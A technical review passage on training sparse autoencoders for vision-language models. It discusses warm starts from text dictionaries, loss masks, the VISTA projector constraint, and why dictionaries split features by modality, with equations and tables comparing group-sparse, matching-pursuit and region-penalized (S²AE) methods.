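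In LLaVA-MORE, four-fifths of the most rotated features had almost no visual energy, and the optimizer may be partly responsible. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. With the group's settings, a feature that fires after a long inactive period gets a step about 30 times the usual size. At their learning rate and 4,096 dimensions, one such step could turn a unit-length decoder direction by about eight degrees. A rare feature could therefore rank among the most rotated after a handful of examples, so the energy cutoff matters more than it first appears.

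Batra and colleagues tested how much of the drift depends on chance by retraining eight PaliGemma 2 layers with a different random seed and data order. The mean cosine similarity between the two versions of a feature was 0.93, and 84% of features scored at least 0.9. Only 0.44% had their best match at another index. Both runs started from the same text dictionary, so they would have agreed perfectly even if training had changed nothing. The result shows that fine-tuning is repeatable, but comparing runs from two random initializations would be a harder test of whether the features are stable.

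The seed test still helps in judging the rotation cutoff. If two runs scatter independently around a shared direction and have a cosine of 0.93 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.96 with that direction. The cutoff for the most rotated quarter in PaliGemma 2 is 0.881, so features below it have typically moved further than chance would explain. Chance may explain much more of the movement for the one feature in six that scored below 0.9 between seeds. Batra and colleagues report a mean of 0.98 for their ten main spatial features, but not how much the two runs' adapted sets overlap.

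### A good mask for comparison, a doubtful one for image features

The text-only mask is a sensible choice for comparing a VLM with its text-only backbone because it keeps the dictionary close enough to the original to compare feature by feature. Text tokens can also carry the visual information that the model uses in its answer. An image-only mask would shift the feature directions so much in early layers that a shared index would be weak evidence that two features match.

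The selected features influence behaviour. Removing a single spatial feature lowered VSR accuracy by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5-2B, but changed general VQA results by at most 1.5 points. Removing randomly chosen features from PaliGemma 2 lowered VSR accuracy by only 0.5 points. Batra and colleagues measured each feature on the examples that activate it most strongly, where its effect should be largest.

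A text-only mask is less suited to finding features of the image itself, because it doesn't train the SAE to learn directions that occur only in image tokens. The Oxford papers don't report how well their text-only SAEs reconstruct those tokens.

The name "visual energy" can also be misleading. Naghashyar and colleagues measured it at text positions in prompts with an image, because the SAEs were trained on text tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "left" in the question would therefore pass the visual-energy test.

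Batra and colleagues address this by replacing the question with neutral prompts and keeping only the features that still fire, and by changing the image while leaving the text alone. Replacing the image with random noise lowered the mean activation of PaliGemma 2's spatial features by 13.2%, its safety features by 8.6% and its text-reading features by 28.7%. A plain grey image lowered them by 8.3%, 21.8% and 36.8%, respectively. The features do respond to images, but the spatial ones keep at least about 87% of their activation under either replacement, so they look more like text features that the image adjusts than detectors of image content.

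### Do text dictionaries fit image tokens in later layers?

The decoder drift agrees with the earlier result of Venhoff and colleagues, whose text SAEs fitted the image tokens of a frozen language model poorly until about layer 18 of 26. For their text baseline, they wrote out the information in each image's answer as a text prompt. They excluded the first token, so a massive activation there can't have inflated the baseline. The SAEs matched the model closely but not exactly, because Gemma Scope had been trained on Gemma 2 2B and the VLM used the instruction-tuned version.

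A text dictionary seems to be a poor starting point for image tokens in early layers, but whether it is a good one in late layers depends on the backbone. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar setup with three backbones and three vision encoders. Image tokens converged with text in the late layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but not at any depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the reconstruction error stayed high and image tokens kept activating far too many text features.

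Long image tokens could produce both symptoms. But the descriptions of the most active features also rarely matched anything in the picture, and length alone doesn't easily explain that.

The Llama model may have had a badly trained projector. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about the objects in an image and how they relate, it scored slightly below the much smaller Gemma 2 2B with all three encoders. Naghashyar and colleagues found that decoder directions realigned in the later layers of LLaVA-MORE, which also has a Llama 3.1 backbone, but one that was updated during multimodal training. Late alignment therefore seems to depend on how the VLM was trained as well as on which language model it uses.

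### Fitting the image tokens to the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues also tried the reverse of adapting an SAE. In their method, VISTA, the text SAEs, vision encoder and language model all stay fixed, and training changes only the linear projector. The projector has to help the model predict the right text and also produce image tokens that the text SAEs can reconstruct:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \left\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \right\rVert_2^2$$

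Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $e^l$ is an image token's vector at layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of layers with the extra term. The team used the first five layers because, in a test with Gemma 2 2B, this kept benchmark scores closest to those of the unconstrained model. Training the projector took 200 to 290 GPU-hours.

With the constraint, image tokens fit the text SAEs about as well as text tokens did, from the first layer on, in all three backbones. For a DINOv2 encoder with Gemma 2 2B, the share of images in which a top feature's text label matched something visible roughly tripled. It reached 63% on ordinary images and 58% on sketches, paintings and clip art, which are rare in the training data.

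The team then edited objects in the scene by adding or subtracting text-feature directions at the patches that contained those objects. A language model rated the resulting descriptions from 0 to 2, with 2 for a successful edit that left the rest of the scene accurate. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, the constrained model averaged 1.43 for removing an object and 1.46 for replacing it, compared with 0.22 and 0.06 for an unconstrained model.

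Vector length may account for some of these gains. The new loss uses raw squared error, so the projector can lower it by making image-token vectors shorter, and an edit of fixed size changes a shorter vector more. A useful control would train the projector to match the typical norm of text tokens, without any SAE loss. If that control also raised the label-matching rate, much of VISTA's benefit would come from closing the norm gap.

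The results depend heavily on the encoder. With CLIP, which LLaVA models use, the constrained Gemma 2 2B scored only 0.40 for removal and 0.18 for replacement, slightly below the unconstrained version. One reason is that CLIP's most strongly activated patch for an object was inside the object's bounding box only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for DINOv2. Text labels on CLIP's image tokens may therefore describe the picture correctly but be in the wrong place.

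The constraint also changes the model's accuracy on image-understanding tasks. The table shows accuracy without and with the constraint on GQA and on POPE, which tests whether a model's answers include objects that aren't in the image.

| Language model | Encoder | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 81.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 76.6 → 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 49.6 → 44.2 | 83.1 → 76.4 |
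| Gemma 2 9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.3 → 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 76.6 → 84.2 |

The constraint improved the Llama model but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, which is slightly larger, on both benchmarks. This doesn't fit well with Kravets and colleagues' suggestion that the constraint regularizes larger models. The Llama model may have improved because its unconstrained baseline was weak.

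VISTA is most useful to someone who is building a VLM and wants to read its image tokens through existing text labels. It can't explain a VLM that already exists, because retraining the projector produces a different model. It also limits what the SAE can describe, since a visual property with no counterpart in the text dictionary will activate a broader feature or none that fits.

### Choosing a start and a mask

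The main advantage of a warm start is that it preserves continuity with the text dictionary while using little compute. The Oxford group adapted its dictionaries on eight GPUs, with one job per layer. Kravets and colleagues argue that extending text SAEs to images takes a prohibitive amount of compute, citing what went into Gemma Scope, but continuing from a finished dictionary avoids most of that computation.

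Relabeling features is a more lasting burden. Kravets and colleagues estimate that it would take about half a million language-model requests for Gemma 2 2B. Most existing labels probably still apply if the loss counts only text tokens, but many early-layer features may need new ones if it also counts image tokens.

The drawback of a warm start is that the dictionary is organized around text. Features for programming languages or legal phrases take up space even if no image data activates them. When image tokens do activate such a feature, training may change it to represent something unrelated, while its index and old label stay the same. The reconstruction loss doesn't measure whether a feature represents an image well or remains mainly because it was in the initial dictionary.

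A warm start with a text-only mask is the best-supported choice for comparison with the base model. Image tokens have to count in the loss if the goal is to learn image features. A warm start should still save training and preserve some labels in later layers, where directions rotated less in LLaVA-MORE. In early layers it mostly saves computation, so a developer who has the compute for a long run should also train from a random start and compare the two dictionaries on image tokens.

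A compromise would be to freeze the text dictionary and train additional features on what it leaves unexplained in the image tokens. This would keep every inherited label and direction, and the new features would show what the text dictionary lacked. The frozen features could still fire misleadingly on image tokens, especially in early layers. Neither Oxford paper tried this approach.

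## Which features does the dictionary learn from a mixed stream?

A feature in a dictionary trained on image and text tokens can fire only on images, only on text, or on both. If almost every feature fires on just one modality, the dictionary is modality-split. Such a dictionary will usually lack a single feature that fires on both dogs in photographs and the word "dog" in questions. The reconstruction loss doesn't specifically reward shared features. Under a sparsity limit, it can favour two features for one concept even when the model represents that concept along a common direction in both modalities.

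### Why one concept can take two features

Suppose a backbone represents "dog" with strength 3 along a direction $s$ in both modalities. Each image token also carries an offset of strength 4 along a direction $m_I$, and each text token an offset of strength 4 along $m_T$. The three directions have length one and are at right angles:

$$x_{\text{image}} = 3s + 4m_I, \qquad x_{\text{text}} = 3s + 4m_T$$

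A shared dictionary contains $s$, $m_I$ and $m_T$, and needs two active features per token. A split dictionary contains one feature for each whole vector, $d_I = 0.6s + 0.8m_I$ and $d_T = 0.6s + 0.8m_T$, and needs only one active feature per token, with activation 5.

Both dictionaries reconstruct the tokens perfectly if two features may be active. If TopK allows only one, the shared dictionary does best by keeping the offset, but it loses 36% of the squared length, including everything about the dog. An L1 penalty also favours the split dictionary, because its activations add up to 5 instead of 7. The cosine similarity between $d_I$ and $d_T$ is only 0.36, so someone comparing decoder directions could easily miss that they represent the same concept.

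For 1,000 concepts, the split dictionary needs 2,000 features, while the shared dictionary needs 1,002. Splitting saves only one active feature per token, however many concepts the token contains, because each token has only one offset. That is a fifth of the active features when each token is allowed five, but less than half a percent when it is allowed 256. When a token contains several concepts, the split features add up to the right offset only if the total strength of the active concepts hardly varies. Splitting should therefore be most common in large dictionaries with few active features per token.

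Subtracting a separate mean from each modality before training would remove the offsets, so one shared feature with activation 3 would reconstruct both tokens. The SAE's single decoder bias can't remove both offsets at once.

*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* formalizes this. It calls a dictionary modality-split if the sparse codes of an image and a text never share an active feature. Assuming that matching embeddings point in broadly similar directions, the paper proves that any split dictionary with $K$ active features per input can be turned into one where matching images and texts do share a feature, with at most $K+1$ active features per input. Under that assumption, at least one of the image's features must resemble one of the text's features, so the text can use that image feature plus a new feature for the remainder. In the dog example, the text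 token becomes 1.8 times $d_I$ plus 4.7 times a new direction.

The new dictionary can need one extra entry for every matching pair in the data, which is impractical for millions of pairs, and the overlap between two codes may be tiny. The theorem therefore shows that splitting is avoidable in principle, but not that a compact shared dictionary exists.

### Splitting in whole-image and whole-caption embeddings

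Most direct evidence on splitting comes from the single pooled vectors that CLIP and similar encoders produce for each whole image or caption, rather than from token streams.

Papadimitriou and colleagues used such embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Their modality score for feature $j$ is the image share of its average activation:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_j]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_j] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_j]}$$

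In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. Weighting each feature by its energy (its average activation) made the split sharper. In the SigLIP2 dictionary of 4,096 features, 512 accounted for about 99% of the energy.

Many of the single-modality features still seem to form pairs. Papadimitriou and colleagues searched for features that have similar decoder directions and fire on matching images and captions. For example, they linked an image feature for surfboards to a cluster of caption features about surfboards. We would expect such pairs from the dog example, where one concept has two partly aligned features.

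They also varied the training mixture in seven steps, from five images per caption to five captions per image. Whichever modality was in the majority gained features, while the highest-energy features stayed in similar places on two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries. The evidence for that stability is visual, but they did measure stability across random seeds. When they retrained on the same data with different seeds, the average similarity between matched features was only 0.16 for the whole dictionary but 0.92 for the 512 highest-energy features. The unstable features included some for coherent but rare concepts, such as yaks.

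### Two ways to get more shared features

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reduced the split by changing the encoder. A standard SAE computes all its activations in one step, but the paper's matching-pursuit SAE chooses one feature at a time. It takes the dictionary direction with the largest inner product with the input, subtracts the input's component along that direction, and repeats this on what remains.

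Costa and colleagues tested the matching-pursuit SAE on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, sampling images and captions equally. Features in standard SAEs again had modality scores near the extremes, while many in the matching-pursuit SAE scored in the middle. They suggest that the early steps remove modality-specific information and leave the shared part for later steps. On the dog image, the encoder would first remove the offset of 4 and then find the shared direction with strength 3.

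However, if the dictionary also contained $d_I$, the encoder would choose it first, since its inner product with the image token is 5. So choosing features one at a time doesn't rule out a split, and the suggested mechanism remains a hypothesis. A score near 0.5 shows only that a feature is about equally active in both modalities, and the feature could still respond to unrelated things in each.

The group-sparse paper instead changes the training loss. For a matching image and caption with codes $z$ and $w$, it adds the penalty

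$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \sum_j \sqrt{z_j^2 + w_j^2}$$

The penalty is 2 if the image and caption activate different features at strength 1 each, but about 1.41 if they both activate the same feature at that strength. The full method also switches off the same random subset of features for both members of a pair before TopK selection, and gives each modality its own bias.

The table shows how many features fired at least once on 10,000 held-out images, on their captions, on both or on neither.

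| Embeddings | SAE | Image only | Text only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on COCO | Standard TopK | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP, trained on COCO | Group-sparse with masking | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |
| SigLIP2, trained on CC3M | Standard TopK | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP2, trained on CC3M | Group-sparse with masking | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
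| AIMv2, trained on CC3M | Standard TopK | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |
| AIMv2, trained on CC3M | Group-sparse with masking | 185 | 216 | 3,910 | 7,977 |

The method adds shared features in all three models, and with SigLIP2 and AIMv2 most of the added features would otherwise be dead. Even the standard SAEs have more features in the "both" column than in either single-modality column, which seems to contradict the near-total split that Papadimitriou and colleagues report. The counting rule probably explains much of the difference. A feature that fires equally strongly on 1,000 images and one caption counts as "both" here, but has a modality score of 0.999.

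A more demanding test classifies images by comparing their sparse codes with those of the class names. On ImageNet with CLIP embeddings, this identified the right class for 30.3% of images with a standard TopK SAE and 37.3% with the full method. The original embeddings reached 68.6%, so even the full method's codes lose much of the match between images and text.

The paper's results for the standard SAE at different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels partly fit the dog example. With 64 active features, ImageNet accuracy fell from 35.7% to 30.4% as the dictionary grew from 4 to 16 times the embedding's width. A larger dictionary should reconstruct at least as well, so the drop suggests that the extra features went to separate image and text versions of the same concepts. With 16 active features, there was no clear trend. At a fixed dictionary size, accuracy rose with the number of active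 features. This also fits the example, but it may be because a code with more active features keeps more information.

### What may carry over to tokens

Shukor and Cord found that image and text tokens occupy separate cones in the backbone, as in the dog example. It is less certain that the backbone also has the example's common direction. CLIP is trained to pull matching images and captions together, but a backbone is trained only to predict the next word. Krojer and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between an image token and even its nearest text vector was often below 0.4. The theorem's assumption that matching vectors are similar could therefore fail for many patches.

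Embedding experiments also leave out the norm gap, the outliers and the surplus of image tokens. The group-sparse loss needs paired inputs, and an image patch has no matching word piece unless someone labels which regions match which phrases. Matching pursuit doesn't need pairs, but in its simplest form it searches the whole dictionary once for every active feature. At 256 active features per token, encoding would take roughly 256 times as much compute as with a standard SAE.

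### S²AE: using image regions to shape the features

Liao and colleagues give the most detailed count of feature types in a backbone. They trained S²AE and a standard TopK SAE on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using images with one-sentence captions written by another VLM. Each dictionary has 114,688 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream, with $k = 256$.

They wanted to fix features whose active patches don't form a sensible region, such as a park-bench feature that also fires on grass. S²AE therefore first groups each image's patches into 20 regions. The distance between patches $i$ and $j$ is

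$$d_{ij} = d^A_{ij}\,\bigl(d^S_{ij}\bigr)^{0.02}$$

Here $d^A_{ij}$ is small if patches $i$ and $j$ attend strongly to each other, on average across all layers and both directions, and $d^S_{ij}$ is their distance on the patch grid. Both range from 0 to 1. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merges the closest patches or groups. When it used attention alone, the regions contained stray patches far from the main object. Liao and colleagues used 50 samples to choose an exponent that balances attention and position.

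Two penalties then act on the image patches. They use only whether a feature fires, so if feature $j$ fires on $n_{gj}$ patches of region $g$, its score there is $s_{gj} = \sqrt{n_{gj}}$. With $N$ features and $G$ regions, the penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exclusive}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \Bigl(\sum_g s_{gj}\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \sum_j s_{gj}$$

The exclusive penalty discourages a feature from firing in several regions. Ignoring the constant $1/N$, the penalty is $4^2 = 16$ for a feature that fires on 16 patches of one region and $16^2 = 256$ for one that fires on a single patch in each of 16 regions. The group penalty encourages patches in the same region to use the same features. Ignoring the factor $1/G$, this penalty is 4 when one feature fires on all 16 patches of a region and 16 when 16 different features fire on one patch each.

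The exclusive penalty can also separate things that belong together. If a picture has two dogs in different regions, each covering 16 patches, the penalty is $(4+4)^2 = 64$ for a single dog feature but 32 in total for one feature per dog. Liao and colleagues show an example where S²AE distinguishes individual people, which they count as finer detail, but it could equally be a side effect of the penalty. The penalty also discourages features for properties of a whole picture, such as lighting or style.

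### Do the features match regions better?

Liao and colleagues measure how well a feature's active patches match a region using intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches in both divided by the number in either. For each active feature, they take the IoU with its best-matching region, then average over features on 5,000 images. At layer 15, the average was 0.516 with the standard SAE and 0.594 with S²AE. The mean gain over all four layers was about 0.06, even though S²AE used fewer active features per token.

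The regions in this test come from the same clustering method that shapes the training loss. A higher score therefore shows that the penalties work as designed, but it is weaker evidence that the features match real objects. Object outlines drawn by people would give an independent test.

The ablation separates the two penalties. The last column measures how much the sets of active features overlap between patches of the same region.

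| Penalties | Match between features and regions | Feature overlap within a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

All of the gain in region matching comes from the exclusive penalty. The features of patches within a region overlap less with both penalties than with neither, even though the method aimed in part to make regions more consistent. A likely reason is that much of the overlap in the standard SAE comes from features active across a whole image, which the exclusive penalty suppresses most.

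### How many features are shared in the backbone?

To find out what each feature represents, Liao and colleagues collected its ten strongest examples from images and its ten strongest from text. A VLM described the active image patches, and a language model summarized each set and judged whether the two summaries agreed. At layer 5, describing the patches first gave a usable summary for 98.8% of the standard SAE's features, compared with 66.4% when a VLM had to summarize all the examples at once.

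A feature counts as multimodal if it has a usable summary for both modalities, even if the two summaries don't match. The table lists values for the standard SAE first, then for S²AE. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

| Layer | Multimodal | Multimodal features whose summaries agree | Multimodal with agreement, as a share of all | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% | 18% → 26% |
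| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% | 19% → 50% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% | 27% → 58% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% | 27% → 42% |

Only about a fifth to a quarter of the standard dictionary's features represent the same thing in images and text, although by the loose definition the dictionary is far from split by modality. One S²AE feature has the summary "pug dog" for images and the word "umpire" for text. Other features match, such as one for dogs with their tongues out.

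TopK may create mismatched features because it lets every text token use up to 256 features, whether or not that many are relevant. If the dictionary has few features for text, which seems likely when only 5% to 7% of its features are text-only, text tokens may activate image features that happen to point in a direction useful for reconstruction. Such a feature would look multimodal without representing a shared concept. One test would be to check whether the mismatched features activate much more weakly on text than on images, relative to vector length.

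S²AE raises the agreement rate in every layer, and Liao and colleagues conclude that better visual structure improves the alignment between modalities. But S²AE also has fewer multimodal features, so the share of all features with matching summaries falls in three of the four layers. The share of image-only features grows, possibly because giving each region its own features requires more features for images.

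The monosemanticity score, which also needs careful interpretation, measures how similar a feature's activating inputs are according to SigLIP2. For multimodal features, S²AE raised the image score from 0.49–0.51 to 0.50–0.55 and the text score from about 0.87 to about 0.89. The text result is more surprising because the penalties apply only to image patches.

However, the score for image-only features fell in three of the four layers. If S²AE moved the less coherent features out of the multimodal group, the group's average would rise without any feature improving. Averaged over multimodal and image-only features together, the image score rose from 0.51 to 0.54 at layer 5 but fell slightly at layers 10, 15 and 20.

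Text scores are much higher than image scores in both dictionaries, and Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that coherent image features are harder to learn. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SigLIP2 may give any two short captions a higher similarity than any two image regions. The captions also all came from one prompt, so they probably resemble each other in style. Subtracting the average similarity of random inputs in each modality would show how much of the gap remains.

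Evidence from LLaVA models points to some sharing as well. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on LLaVA-1.5 and found examples of features that respond to the same concept in images and in text. They also found that visual features persist through the early layers of the language model. They call both findings preliminary, and examples alone can't show how common shared features are. Raters working with Rajaram and colleagues found that the share of multimodal features in LLaVA-NeXT rose with depth, whereas the share of features with agreement in Qwen2.5-VL's standard SAE stayed roughly flat from layer 5 to layer 20. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the models, the sparsity levels and the definitions of "multimodal" all differ.

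### Which training choices shift features between modalities?

The choices discussed in earlier sections should all affect how many features the dictionary learns for images, text or both, but the evidence is stronger for some choices than for others.

| Choice | Plausible effect | What experiments show |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the norm gap | More text features, and more shared features that fire on text | No comparison in a backbone |
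| Changing the token ratio | More features for the majority modality | Papadimitriou and colleagues found this on joint embeddings, mainly among low-energy features |
| Counting only text tokens in the loss | No incentive to learn image-only features | Decoder directions stay closer to the text dictionary; no count of feature types |
| Removing each modality's mean | Less reason to give one concept two features | No test of this change alone |
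| Penalizing scattered image features | More image-only features | Liao and colleagues found this in all four layers |

The norm gap can make a shared feature look like an image feature even if its direction is equally useful for both modalities. Suppose the feature's activation is 1 on image tokens and 0.1 on text tokens because the image vectors are ten times as long. With the BatchTopK cutoff of 0.18 from the earlier example, the feature fires only on image tokens. Correcting the norms would make it fire on both without any change to the decoder.

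With TopK, the gap could instead make more features appear multimodal. If a large image loss leaves the dictionary with few text features, text tokens have to be encoded with image features, which then fire on both modalities. The number of features that fire on both is therefore a poor measure of sharing without a check that each feature responds to the same thing in images and text.

The Oxford group's adapted features all come from dictionaries trained only on text tokens, so they can't show how a loss mask changes the number of image-only features.

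The most direct test of the dog example is to subtract each modality's mean. The group-sparse method gives each modality its own bias, which can absorb an average offset, but it also adds the group-sparsity penalty and, in its full form, masking. No experiment in the paper changes only the biases, so their contribution is unknown.

### Is the split in the dictionary or in the model?

A dictionary split into image and text features might accurately describe a model that represents images and text separately. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many high-energy feature directions distinguish images from captions almost perfectly, so those features follow a real difference in the embeddings. Their high-energy features also reappeared across random seeds, but this doesn't show whether the split comes from the model or from the training loss, because a loss that favours splitting would produce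 a split in every run.

Steering experiments on a backbone give stronger evidence that image and text features are separate in the model itself. Rajaram and colleagues could steer LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens with directions computed from other images, but not with directions computed from words. If later layers used a common direction for "dog", the word-based direction should have had some effect, unless its text-specific part outweighed the shared part. The model may therefore have separate image and text features for the concepts they tested.

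Dictionaries trained with matching pursuit or the group-sparse loss learn more shared features from the same kinds of embeddings, so the data don't make a standard SAE's split inevitable. These dictionaries are also biased, since the group-sparse loss directly rewards sharing.

Reconstruction error can't show whether the split comes from the model or the SAE, because both dictionaries in the dog example can reconstruct the tokens perfectly. Researchers could test this by taking the image and text features for dogs, removing the modality-specific part of each direction, and adding the shared part to image tokens in one run and to text tokens in another. If the model starts to describe dogs in both runs, it uses a common direction, and the SAE's sparsity limit is the more likely cause of the split. If only the full image feature works on image tokens and only the full text feature works on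 text tokens, the split probably comes from the model. An easier first step would be to subtract each modality's mean and retrain the SAE, since any two features that merge were probably separate only because of the difference in means.
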